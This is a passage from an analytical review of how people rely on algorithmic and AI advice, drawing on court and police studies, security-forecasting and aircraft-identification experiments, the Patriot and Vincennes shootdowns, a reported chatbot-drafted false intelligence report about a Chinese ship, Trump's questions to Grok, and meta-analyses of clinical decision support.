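Some police officers ignored predictions of where crime would happen, much as doctors click past alerts. Others tampered with the antennas on patrol cars so that managers could not listen in. The technology that directed the officers' work also let their superiors monitor it, which gave officers a motive to resist that is less prominent in the clinical research. An officer may resist such a system even when its predictions are good.

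Gaming by court staff was closer to that of doctors who entered a false reason to get a scan approved. Staff who filled in a risk assessment could adjust their entries until the score matched their own opinion of the defendant. This does more damage in a court than in a clinic, because often one person enters the data and another reads the score. A judge may take a high score as independent support for a probation officer's view, even though that view produced the score. The doctors who told GPT-4 their own diagnosis first had a similar problem, since its analysis then partly repeated theirs.

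Open criticism is the most useful of the three responses because, like a recorded override, it lets the people who run the tool see and investigate the disagreement. Brayne and Christin's observations can't show how common each response is, and staff who game a system have good reason to hide it from a visiting researcher.

Allegheny County's score was harder to game because the software took its inputs directly from public records. But this also meant that screeners neither entered the figures nor saw them next to the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have discovered the fault if the screen had displayed the values behind each score. They add that the same display might have led screeners to stop checking the original records, which had protected them from the wrong scores.

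## Security professionals in experiments, simulated crises and air defence

Officials who advise a government in a military crisis get much less practice than judges and case workers, who decide similar cases every day. Researchers have seldom tested how these officials respond to a machine's advice, and there are two opposing predictions. Experienced experts may be too sure of themselves to use good advice, or people with only minutes to decide may accept bad advice because they can't check it.

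In *Computer says, “war”?*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect that leaders will defer too much to AI when deciding whether to go to war. They argue that language models imitate human reasoning so well that leaders may credit them with judgment, which Erskine and Miller think the models lack, and that ordinary automation bias would add to the effect. They did not test this prediction.

### Forecasters who took little advice

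The best-known experiment with security professionals supports the opposite prediction. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice they received. Someone who guesses 140, is advised that the answer is 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

In one of their experiments, 202 lay people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. People who thought the estimate came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for people who thought it came from other participants. In another experiment, people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose an algorithm's over their own. Those who preferred their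 own estimate seem to have done so more from confidence in their judgment than from dislike of machines.

Logg and colleagues then recruited 70 American national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, and 301 online workers. Both groups guessed the man's weight and made three forecasts in 2016. They estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars that year, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of the year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on the forecasts came from a public forecasting tournament, but half the participants read that an algorithm had produced it.

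The lay people again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the roughly 30% usual in such research. They were about as accurate as the lay people when the advice came from people, but less accurate when it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate.

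That conclusion rests on only three events, and the advice did poorly on them overall. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain, but 1.55 on the sanctions, which it gave a 12% chance and which came two days before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 someone would have scored by answering 50% to all three questions. Ignoring this advice could have hurt the professionals' accuracy only if their own first forecasts were, on balance, even further off. A 12% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, but three outcomes are too few to show that the professionals should have listened.

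The evidence that the professionals took little advice is stronger. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which practicing attorneys also gave less weight than law students to advice about likely verdicts. Some of this is reasonable, because people who know more should change their minds less. The professionals also discounted human advice, so their behavior is not evidence that they particularly distrust machines. They knew only that the adviser was "an algorithm," whereas an official today might know the AI system by name and have used it for months.

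### Identifying aircraft in nine countries and at West Point

Knowledge of AI may also affect how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They argue that the public is a fair stand-in because low-ranking personnel, rather than senior leaders, do the kind of task used in the study.

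Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI are impressed by it but have not yet learned its limits.

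The rise and fall are modest, and few people were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The researchers also counted every change of answer, whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so the result shows how much people relied on the AI but not whether those who knew most about AI relied on it well.

Participants followed the AI slightly more often in the harder rounds. This may not be an effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, and participants who couldn't see the tail, for example, had good reason to take advice.

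In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0% of the time. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the paper estimates rates of 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

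They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that cadets are as prone to under-reliance as anyone else. But this figure seems to count cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer as rejecting correct advice. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, so there were roughly 524 easier rounds with advice across all cadets. The researchers counted 516, which must include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

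The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to resist advice. The gap in over-reliance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but neither predicted who followed wrong advice. The result for knowledge of AI weakens their suggestion that the academy's teaching about AI protected the cadets, who may simply have taken more care over a military task. Timing may also have contributed, since the public took the survey in 2022, before language models became widely known.

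Another result suggests that the cadets used the information they had. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But cadets are still students, and experiments with more senior officers have mostly measured attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers expressed more trust in systems that served non-lethal purposes, were precise, left people some control and were subject to international oversight.

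Lushenko sees this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The officers did place conditions on trusting AI, but none of them was given AI advice to follow or reject. The experiment with hotel reviews showed that stated trust is a poor guide to behavior. A tired officer who wants human control in principle might still approve whatever a system recommends.

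### A simulated blockade of Taiwan

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, explored how a president's advisers might respond to AI advice. For the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, they designed a crisis in which China blockades Taiwan, and they asked experts on technology and the region to work through it. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and explain the likely consequences.

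The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and the reasons for its recommendations, and to weigh those recommendations against the views of the human experts in the room. They treated the AI as "just another voice" that had to earn their confidence.

American defense officials had promoted AI as a way to speed up decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that it might slow them down, because leaders would have to interpret and check its output along with everything else. A government could lose the initiative as a result, but the delay could also help if the AI produced options that the group had overlooked.

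The discussion also raised the risk of over-reliance. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. An analyst might hesitate to contradict such an authority, especially when time was short, and the group might settle on the AI's view. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought the participants' earlier experience with the system could determine whether it helped or harmed.

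They also raised a problem that hardly appears in the clinical research. The agency that builds the AI could gain influence over the decision, and the Defense Department has more money to build one than most agencies. If State Department staff then discounted the AI's advice, they might be reacting to a rival agency's assumptions rather than to the fact that the advice came from a machine.

A single exercise like this can reveal what experts ask for and which problems planners have missed, but not how often officials would follow an AI or whether they would be right to. It had one group and one scenario, with no comparison group and no correct answer. The assistant was hypothetical, so nobody had to resist a fluent, detailed recommendation from a real system. Technology experts may also be more curious than a minister about how an AI works.

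Today's language models can easily supply the reasons the experts asked for, but reasons do not always help people catch errors. In the dermatology experiment, a source that seemed to support a wrong answer often persuaded doctors to accept it. Comparing the AI's advice with the judgment of the human experts in the room may be a better check, provided those experts have not consulted the same AI beforehand.

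### The Patriot in 2003

Military crews have worked with automated recommendations under time pressure for decades. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, identify the hostile ones, and guide missiles to shoot them down. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, show that the two systems offer similar levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person identifies each aircraft. At a middle level, the software identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire. At the highest level, the system fires unless a person stops it, so doing nothing has the same effect as approving the launch.

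The two services used these similar machines differently:

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default | Sailors took part in identifying aircraft and could do so by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills more than judgment | Warnings that equipment could fail, and stress on the sailor's own responsibility |
| Attitude to the system | Trust it and react quickly | Prefer the decisions of people |
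| Fatal errors | Two allied aircraft shot down in 2003, killing three people | An airliner shot down in 1988, killing 290 people |

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were in three friendly-fire incidents. On March 23, one shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it, without casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. These incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024). Allied aircraft far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so false alarms were likely to be common, as they are in screening for a rare disease.

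John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the two shootdowns in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). The software classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defense. A British inquiry quoted by Ding found that they had about a minute to decide. Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for these missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training. The crew relied too much on the system, but the Army had given them little reason to doubt it.

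The shooting down of the F/A-18 involved a different kind of error. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Interference between radars then produced a false missile on the screen, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the units were still in automatic mode, this allowed the system to fire. The missile it launched found no target where the false one should have been, and its own radar picked up the F/A-18 instead. The officer had trusted the false track enough to prepare for an attack, but he apparently never meant to approve a shot.

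Engineers had adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to stop missiles in a nuclear war, where a mistaken shot mattered less. When the Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley writes that the apparent success made the Army complacent. It then cut crews' training and experience, although he had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. By 2003 the crews had learned to trust "the system without question."

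A good record can encourage this kind of trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An AI adviser that has been right for months may therefore leave officials unprepared for its first serious mistake.

After the shootdowns, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which can arrive before permission does, and says that it effectively ended the Patriot's role in the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the delay did no harm. Like the hard stop in Philadelphia, the rule prevented one error (shooting down friendly aircraft) but made the opposite error (failing to fire at a real missile) more likely.

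The Army later taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, has described the system as having "man-in-the-loop (human) override" capabilities, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Hawley thinks any such system is in effect fully automatic if its crew is poorly trained.

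### The Vincennes and the limits of skepticism

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane climbing away from an Iranian airport. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The Aegis data showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending toward them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that Aegis worked correctly and that the crew failed to recognize what it showed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin go further, calling the shootdown a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct output. On this reading, the Navy's preference for human judgment led to too little reliance on automation, while the Army's preference for automation led to too much.

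That reading may be too simple. Ding explains that the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to work it out during combat, in their heads or on paper, by comparing altitudes taken at different times. An engineer on the project had argued for an indicator years earlier and lost. A later reconstruction also suggests that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft that was landing far away. If the crew asked about the old number, they would have got accurate data about the wrong plane, and would have been following the system rather than rejecting it.

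Ding also mentions that the crew may have misread a falling distance as a falling altitude. None of these explanations is certain, but each makes the display partly responsible, and telling the crew to trust the machine more would not have fixed the display. If any of them is right, the error resembles the San Francisco overdose, which began with a confusing order form.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's evidence about the Navy's attitude comes partly from a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so the manual may reflect lessons from the disaster rather than what the crew had learned. According to the manual, the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might not be working, but crews who were short of time and got no friendly signal had to assume the aircraft was hostile. Skepticism about a machine does not make people cautious if they are told to treat doubtful targets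 as enemies.

The Navy made another such error in December 2024, when one of its ships mistook an American Super Hornet for a missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

A few disasters can't show which service's approach is safer, because accident reports leave out the many times crews used these systems without incident. The services also faced different threats. Ding argues that contractors settled the design of both systems before operators could test it properly, so training could only compensate for existing faults. This accounts well for the Aegis display and the Patriot's known trouble identifying aircraft, but it doesn't explain why the Army taught its crews to trust a system with known faults.

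### Confidence or haste?

The forecasting experiment and the Patriot incidents are compatible because the people in them were in very different positions. The forecasters had already written down an estimate when the advice arrived, and they did not have to decide within a minute. The Patriot crews started with the machine's classification, had no independent view of the aircraft, and could let the system fire by doing nothing. The crews were also inexperienced, whereas the forecasters' average age was 46. We cannot tell from these cases how much of the difference came from expertise and how much from time pressure.

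The Vincennes case suggests that haste does not always make people rely more on the machine. The crew decided to fire only about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar. Official investigators thought that the crew expected an attack and fitted the data to that expectation, although later analysts put more blame on information overload and the display. If the investigators were right, people in a hurry may fall back on whatever judgment is already available, whether that is the system's classification, as with a Patriot crew, or their own fear of an attack, as on the Vincennes.

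No experiment here has tested that idea directly. Researchers would need to give experienced officials the same advice with and without a strict time limit, and to vary whether the officials formed their own view before seeing it. The closest clinical evidence is the pathology study, whose results on time pressure were mixed.

For now, under-reliance seems more likely among senior advisers who come to a meeting with settled views and have hours to argue. Over-reliance seems more likely for a duty officer who must quickly decide whether a warning is real and has little to check it against. Both errors could occur in the same crisis. A senior adviser might dismiss an AI's policy recommendation but accept a threat assessment without knowing that a junior analyst had copied it from the same system.

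AI is also changing how much time commanders have. In the American war against Iran in 2026, the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to identify targets, reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin. Commanders could use the time saved to check targets. If they use it only to strike faster, they will work in conditions closer to those of the Patriot crews.

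## A false report about a Chinese ship and a president's questions to a chatbot

In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with a chatbot's help. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode on September 18. Two weeks later, TIME reported that President Trump had asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, and neither included confirmation from the government.

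### The report about the ship

The ship was in the Middle East while the United States was at war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest (its list of cargo). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

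The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped.

CNN had four sources, but they did not all confirm every detail. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check that the report was wrong. The remark about a war is also one person's opinion, since nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

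The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not reply to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

### Where someone could have checked

CNN's sources described how the false identification passed through several people. The last column adds checks that each person could plausibly have made.

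| Who | What they had | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst, after the chatbot's answer | The answer and intelligence related to the manifest | Which entry or intercept supported the answer |
| The analyst, after AI wrote the report | A finished report based on that answer | Each statement against the original intelligence |
| Officers planning the interception | A report in the usual format | Who or what had identified the cargo, and whether a second source agreed |
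| Officials just before the operation | The same report, with forces ready to act | The underlying intelligence, which they did examine |
| The boarding party | Orders to board | Nothing until they were on the ship |

The first check was the easiest, because the analyst had the relevant intelligence at hand and no operation was under way. CNN's sources did not say whether the analyst made it. The analyst may also have had no opinion about the cargo before asking, and so had no reason to find the answer odd.

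The second use of AI made the report more convincing without adding any evidence. A chatbot given a conclusion and a template will normally write up the conclusion. If the first answer was tentative, the rewriting could also have removed its caveats, though no account shows whether it did.

Before language models, a report in the standard format was some evidence, though never a guarantee, that a trained person had read the sources and built the argument. Writing such a report took work, and some of that work was checking. AI can now produce a report in the same format without the checking. Readers of the ship report could not see that a chatbot had identified the cargo, or that everything about nuclear components came from that one answer. The nurse in the 2013 overdose was in a similar position when she scanned tablets that matched an order a doctor had already signed.

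Ships carrying nuclear weapons components are rare, so even a chatbot that seldom misidentifies a cargo could raise more false alarms than correct ones, as with the sepsis alarms. The analyst may have had some reason to suspect this ship, which would make the chatbot's identification more likely to be right. But the officers planning the interception could not have allowed for the chatbot's false alarms unless they knew a chatbot was involved.

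Officials, rather than the analyst, caught the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst, but CNN's text credits the officials who "dug deeper." This matters because the analyst was best placed to catch the error but missed it, and a last-minute review caught it instead.

Someone examined the evidence before armed personnel boarded a foreign ship, which could be a sign that the military's safeguards work. But CNN doesn't explain what made the officials look. If they always review the evidence before such an operation, the danger was smaller than it sounds, but it was larger if they looked only because one of them happened to be suspicious. We also can't tell from this episode how often AI causes false reports, because errors that nobody notices don't make the news.

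Analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors found none. One near miss is not enough to show whether chatbots make such errors more common or only make them faster to write up.

### Relying on AI without knowing it

Only the analyst is known to have relied on the answer while aware that it came from a chatbot. The officers who prepared the interception relied on a report that looked like a colleague's work, so even officers who distrusted chatbots may have acted on this one's answer.

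This limits what the experiments on automation bias can predict. In those experiments, the researchers told people that the advice came from a machine. An officer who has learned to question AI can use that training only when they know AI is involved. Surveys of officers' trust in AI have the same limitation, because a general's low opinion of chatbots won't affect how they read a report that doesn't mention one.

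When readers don't know that a report came from a chatbot, they can also mistake one error for two independent findings. Suppose reports of a certain kind are wrong 10% of the time. Two analysts who work independently will both be wrong about the same ship only 1% of the time, but two who copy the same chatbot's answer will both be wrong 10% of the time. A commander who thinks they worked separately will then be far too confident. Nobody has reported that this happened with the Chinese ship, but when a report circulates widely, other analysts have many chances to repeat it.

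A label reading "prepared with AI" would help less than one might expect. The Dutch experiments suggest that knowing whether advice comes from a machine may not change what people do. If most reports carried the label, readers would also learn to skip it. The officers needed to know specifically that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and whether anyone had checked its answer against the manifest.

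### Trump's questions to Grok

In the Venezuelan case, the decision-maker knew he was talking to an AI. Cortellessa (2026) reported in *What Trump Has Built*, a TIME profile, that Trump met Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025 and spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy (summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports*, 2026). He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would likely celebrate.

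American forces seized Maduro in early January. Celebrations followed, and Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious," according to officials.

TIME attributed the account of the meeting to one unnamed official who was there, and Trump's opinion of Grok to unnamed officials. It published no response from the White House, Musk or xAI about the exchange. Unless a transcript survives, the wording of the question and answer depends on one person's memory of a conversation about nine months earlier.

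### One correct prediction

Trump had only a little reason to think better of Grok after the celebrations. Suppose a good adviser gets 90% of such predictions right and a poor one gets 60%. Someone who thinks Grok is equally likely to be either should raise the chance that it is good from 50% to 60% after one correct prediction. They would need eight correct predictions in a row to be at least 95% sure that it is good.

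Even this is too generous, because the prediction was easy. Maduro had many opponents, and "many Venezuelans would likely celebrate" would be true even if only a tenth of the country celebrated and the rest were furious. A poor adviser would probably have given the same answer. If a good adviser gets questions like this right 95% of the time and a poor one 90%, a correct answer raises the chance that Grok is a good adviser from 50% to only 51%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 55 correct answers in a row.

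It is unclear how well events confirmed the prediction. House Judiciary Democrats (2026) published a letter to Trump that describes the people celebrating as Venezuelan exiles in the United States. Exiles are more likely than most Venezuelans to have opposed Maduro, so their reaction is weak evidence about opinion inside the country.

Trump also asked questions for hours, and only this prediction has become public. Grok may have made others that turned out wrong. People tend to remember a striking success, much as the less skilled bail judges gave too much weight to one violent crime. The Army similarly judged the Patriot by its apparent success in 1991, with fatal results in 2003.

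A correct answer about whether people would celebrate was also not enough to justify the raid. It mattered more how many people would die, who would govern afterwards and whether the president could lawfully act without Congress. Being right about public opinion gives little reason to trust a chatbot on those questions.

### Did the advice cause the raid?

The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), which carries an AFP story, notes that no evidence shows that Grok determined the operation to capture Maduro. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs by the time of the December meeting, and he may have decided to capture Maduro before he asked Grok. The order of events still suggests a link between Grok's answer and the raid, and Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026)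 raised that possibility as a question in its headline.

To show that the advice mattered, one would need to know what Trump intended before he asked, and what he would have done if Grok had predicted riots against the Americans. TIME reported neither. A decision that matches advice is weak evidence that the advice influenced it. In Dane County, judges would have made most of the decisions that matched the software's advice even if they hadn't seen that advice.

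Grok's answer could still have had some effect, such as removing a remaining doubt. It could also have given Trump an argument for something he already wanted, which would be closer to selective adherence than to automation bias. The reported admiration came after the raid, so it can't have caused the raid. But it could affect how readily he accepts Grok's next answer, which may concern a harder question.

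Chivvis and Kavanagh worried that an agency could gain influence by building the AI that advises the president. A private owner like Musk could gain influence the same way by bringing his own product to the meeting. There is no evidence that Musk or xAI shaped this answer.

### The letter to Trump and records of AI advice

Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about the meeting on October 28, 2026. They asked whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. They argued that any prompts he or his staff had entered into chatbots for official purposes, and the chatbots' answers, belong to the United States and must be preserved.

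Their argument relies on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made a president's official records public property. It covers material that the president or his staff create or receive while carrying out official duties. A question about capturing a foreign leader seems to fit that description. Dille (2026) is more cautious in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*.

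In the letter, Raskin and Garcia also cite the Chinese ship and a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed at least 123 children, which they connect to faulty AI. They requested a closed-door briefing by November 11. The subjects listed in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) include record-keeping rules, contracts with AI companies, cybersecurity, access to the data and any earlier incidents that had raised concerns. Raskin and Garcia also asked what limits applied to entering classified information.

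The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* relays a White House official's assurance to Politico that the staff there keep every record the law requires. This statement neither confirms nor denies the conversation with Grok and leaves open whether the White House considers such a conversation a required record.

Trump's prompts would be as useful as Grok's answers because they would show whether he asked an open question or first said what he hoped to do. Saying that first could have biased Grok's answer toward his view, as happened when doctors gave GPT-4 their diagnoses first. But if an official talks to a chatbot on a visitor's phone, the only copy of the conversation may belong to the visitor or the chatbot company.

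The National Archives and Records Administration has separate guidance for federal agencies. As Wilkinson summarizes it, agencies should keep a record of their AI use and its results if they rely on AI to make decisions, use it to conduct official business or incorporate it into an agency system. Agencies decide for themselves when a use goes beyond personal convenience. The analyst's conversation about the ship seems clearly to qualify as a record that should be kept.

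However, a rule that depends on whether officials relied on the advice could leave a misleading record. An official who asks a chatbot for advice and then rejects it may conclude that there is nothing to keep. The files would then contain mostly advice that officials accepted, and nobody could calculate how often they rejected good or bad advice. Hospitals have better records because their software logs the alerts that doctors dismiss. Archived records also come too late to help the person making the decision. The officers planning to board the ship needed the report itself to show where the identification came from.

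Generative AI, which produces text and images, is spreading quickly through the US government. The Government Accountability Office found that its recorded uses at 11 federal agencies rose ninefold from 2023 to 2024, while recorded uses of all AI doubled, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*. Between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, recorded uses of all AI rose by 148% at the FDA and 78% at CMS. The Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the government's personnel office all use Grok to varying degrees, Wilkinson reports. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan to give leading AI models to its three million civilian and military personnel, at every classification level.

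These inventories count kinds of use, not people or decisions, so a single entry may be a small trial or a chatbot that thousands of staff consult every day. They also don't count the reports that reach senior officials with a chatbot's conclusions in them. CNN's sources said that military and intelligence organizations use different AI tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. A commander who receives reports from several of these organizations can't assume that they were all checked the same way.

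## Which design and institutional factors go with calibrated reliance

The Allegheny County screeners, the clinicians who used TREWS and the few skilled bail judges all showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. Each group could compare the advice with other information, such as a family's file, clinical signs seen at the bedside or facts about a defendant that the algorithm lacked. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information besides the system's classification.

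So people may rely on advice well mainly when they can test it. Having other information is not enough, since most of the bail judges had facts that the algorithm lacked and used them badly. But these few cases differ in too many ways to show which differences matter. Researchers have pooled hundreds of trials of clinical decision support to find out which features make it work, and their results provide a partial check on this idea.

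### What the pooled trials found

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials with 1.2 million patients. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of 4.0 to 7.6. The median share in the comparison groups was 39.4%, so the software would raise it to about 45% in a typical trial. In the 30 trials that measured clinical results, such as how many patients reached their blood pressure target, the median gain was only 0.3 percentage points.

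The gains varied widely. A quarter of the trials reported gains of at least 10 points, and one reported 62. Gains were larger in trials with children and in trials where few patients had been getting the recommended care, but these two factors explained almost none of the variation. Kwan and colleagues concluded that achieving a worthwhile improvement is still "largely a case of trial and error." An earlier review of 41 trials of prescribing software, *Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for prescribing* (Mollon, Chong and colleagues, 2009), found no feature that clearly separated the successes from the failures.

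One likely reason for the small gains is that doctors often don't use the software. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, looked for trials that reported uptake, the share of opportunities in which clinicians used a system. Only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies (12.4%) reported it. Average uptake in those 55 was 34.2%, and the true figure may be lower if researchers tend to report uptake when it is high.

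*Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (Bosetti, Grant and Catho, 2025) describes a hospital trial, COMPASS, in which doctors used antibiotic software in only one in four of the admissions where it applied. The doctors complained that it took extra time, but when the researchers timed them on written cases, prescribing with the software generally took no longer than usual.

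In an analysis they call exploratory, Kouri and colleagues recorded 52 features of each system and found that two predicted higher uptake. One was a formal check that the patient data behind the advice was available and good enough. The other was removing further obstacles to the recommended behavior, such as the cost of a drug. If clinicians would otherwise use a system 34% of the time, estimated uptake is about 63% with the data check and 73% with the obstacles removed. The plausible ranges are very wide, 40% to 82% and 39% to 92%, and only seven of the 58 systems in the analysis had removed such obstacles.

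Both findings make practical sense. A doctor can't use a recommendation that the patient can't afford to follow. Checking the data should also make the advice more accurate. In Allegheny County, it might have revealed the software's fault before any screener saw a wrong score.

*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest effect of a design feature. It covers 66 trials that directly compared two ways of providing decision support. Clinicians followed recommended practice more often when advice appeared automatically than when they had to ask for it, by a median of 22.2 percentage points. That figure comes from only three trials, and the reviewers had little certainty in it. But it fits the experience of Penda Health, which made its language model's checks automatic because clinicians often didn't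 ask for them. Tailoring advice more closely to the patient had smaller benefits, 6.2 points in one trial and a median of 3.0 in three others.

### Should people have to justify an override?

The reviews disagree about whether it helps to make doctors give a reason before they dismiss advice. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 162 randomized trials and found that the odds of success were 11 times as high for systems that required a reason as for those that didn't. For a system with a 55% chance of success without the requirement, that would correspond to a 93% chance with it. The plausible range for the odds ratio is 2 to 64, so the size of the effect is very uncertain even if the association is real.

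Van de Velde and colleagues found that requiring a response to the advice had little or no effect on adherence. In one trial, adherence rose by 0.1 percentage points. In three others, the median result was a fall of 2.0 points.

The direct comparisons should count for more than Roshanov and colleagues' analysis. Each trial in that analysis randomly assigned doctors or patients to have the software or not, but whether the software required a reason was not randomized. The hospitals that chose to require one may have had better software or more capable managers, or may have required reasons only for their most important alerts.

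For example, suppose that requiring a reason has no effect, and that systems succeed 80% of the time at well-run hospitals and 40% elsewhere. If 80% of the systems that require a reason are at well-run hospitals, and only 30% of the other systems are, then 72% of the first group will succeed and 52% of the second. An analyst who couldn't measure how well each hospital was run might attribute the difference to the requirement. A trial that compares the same system with and without the requirement, in similar hospitals, avoids this mistake.

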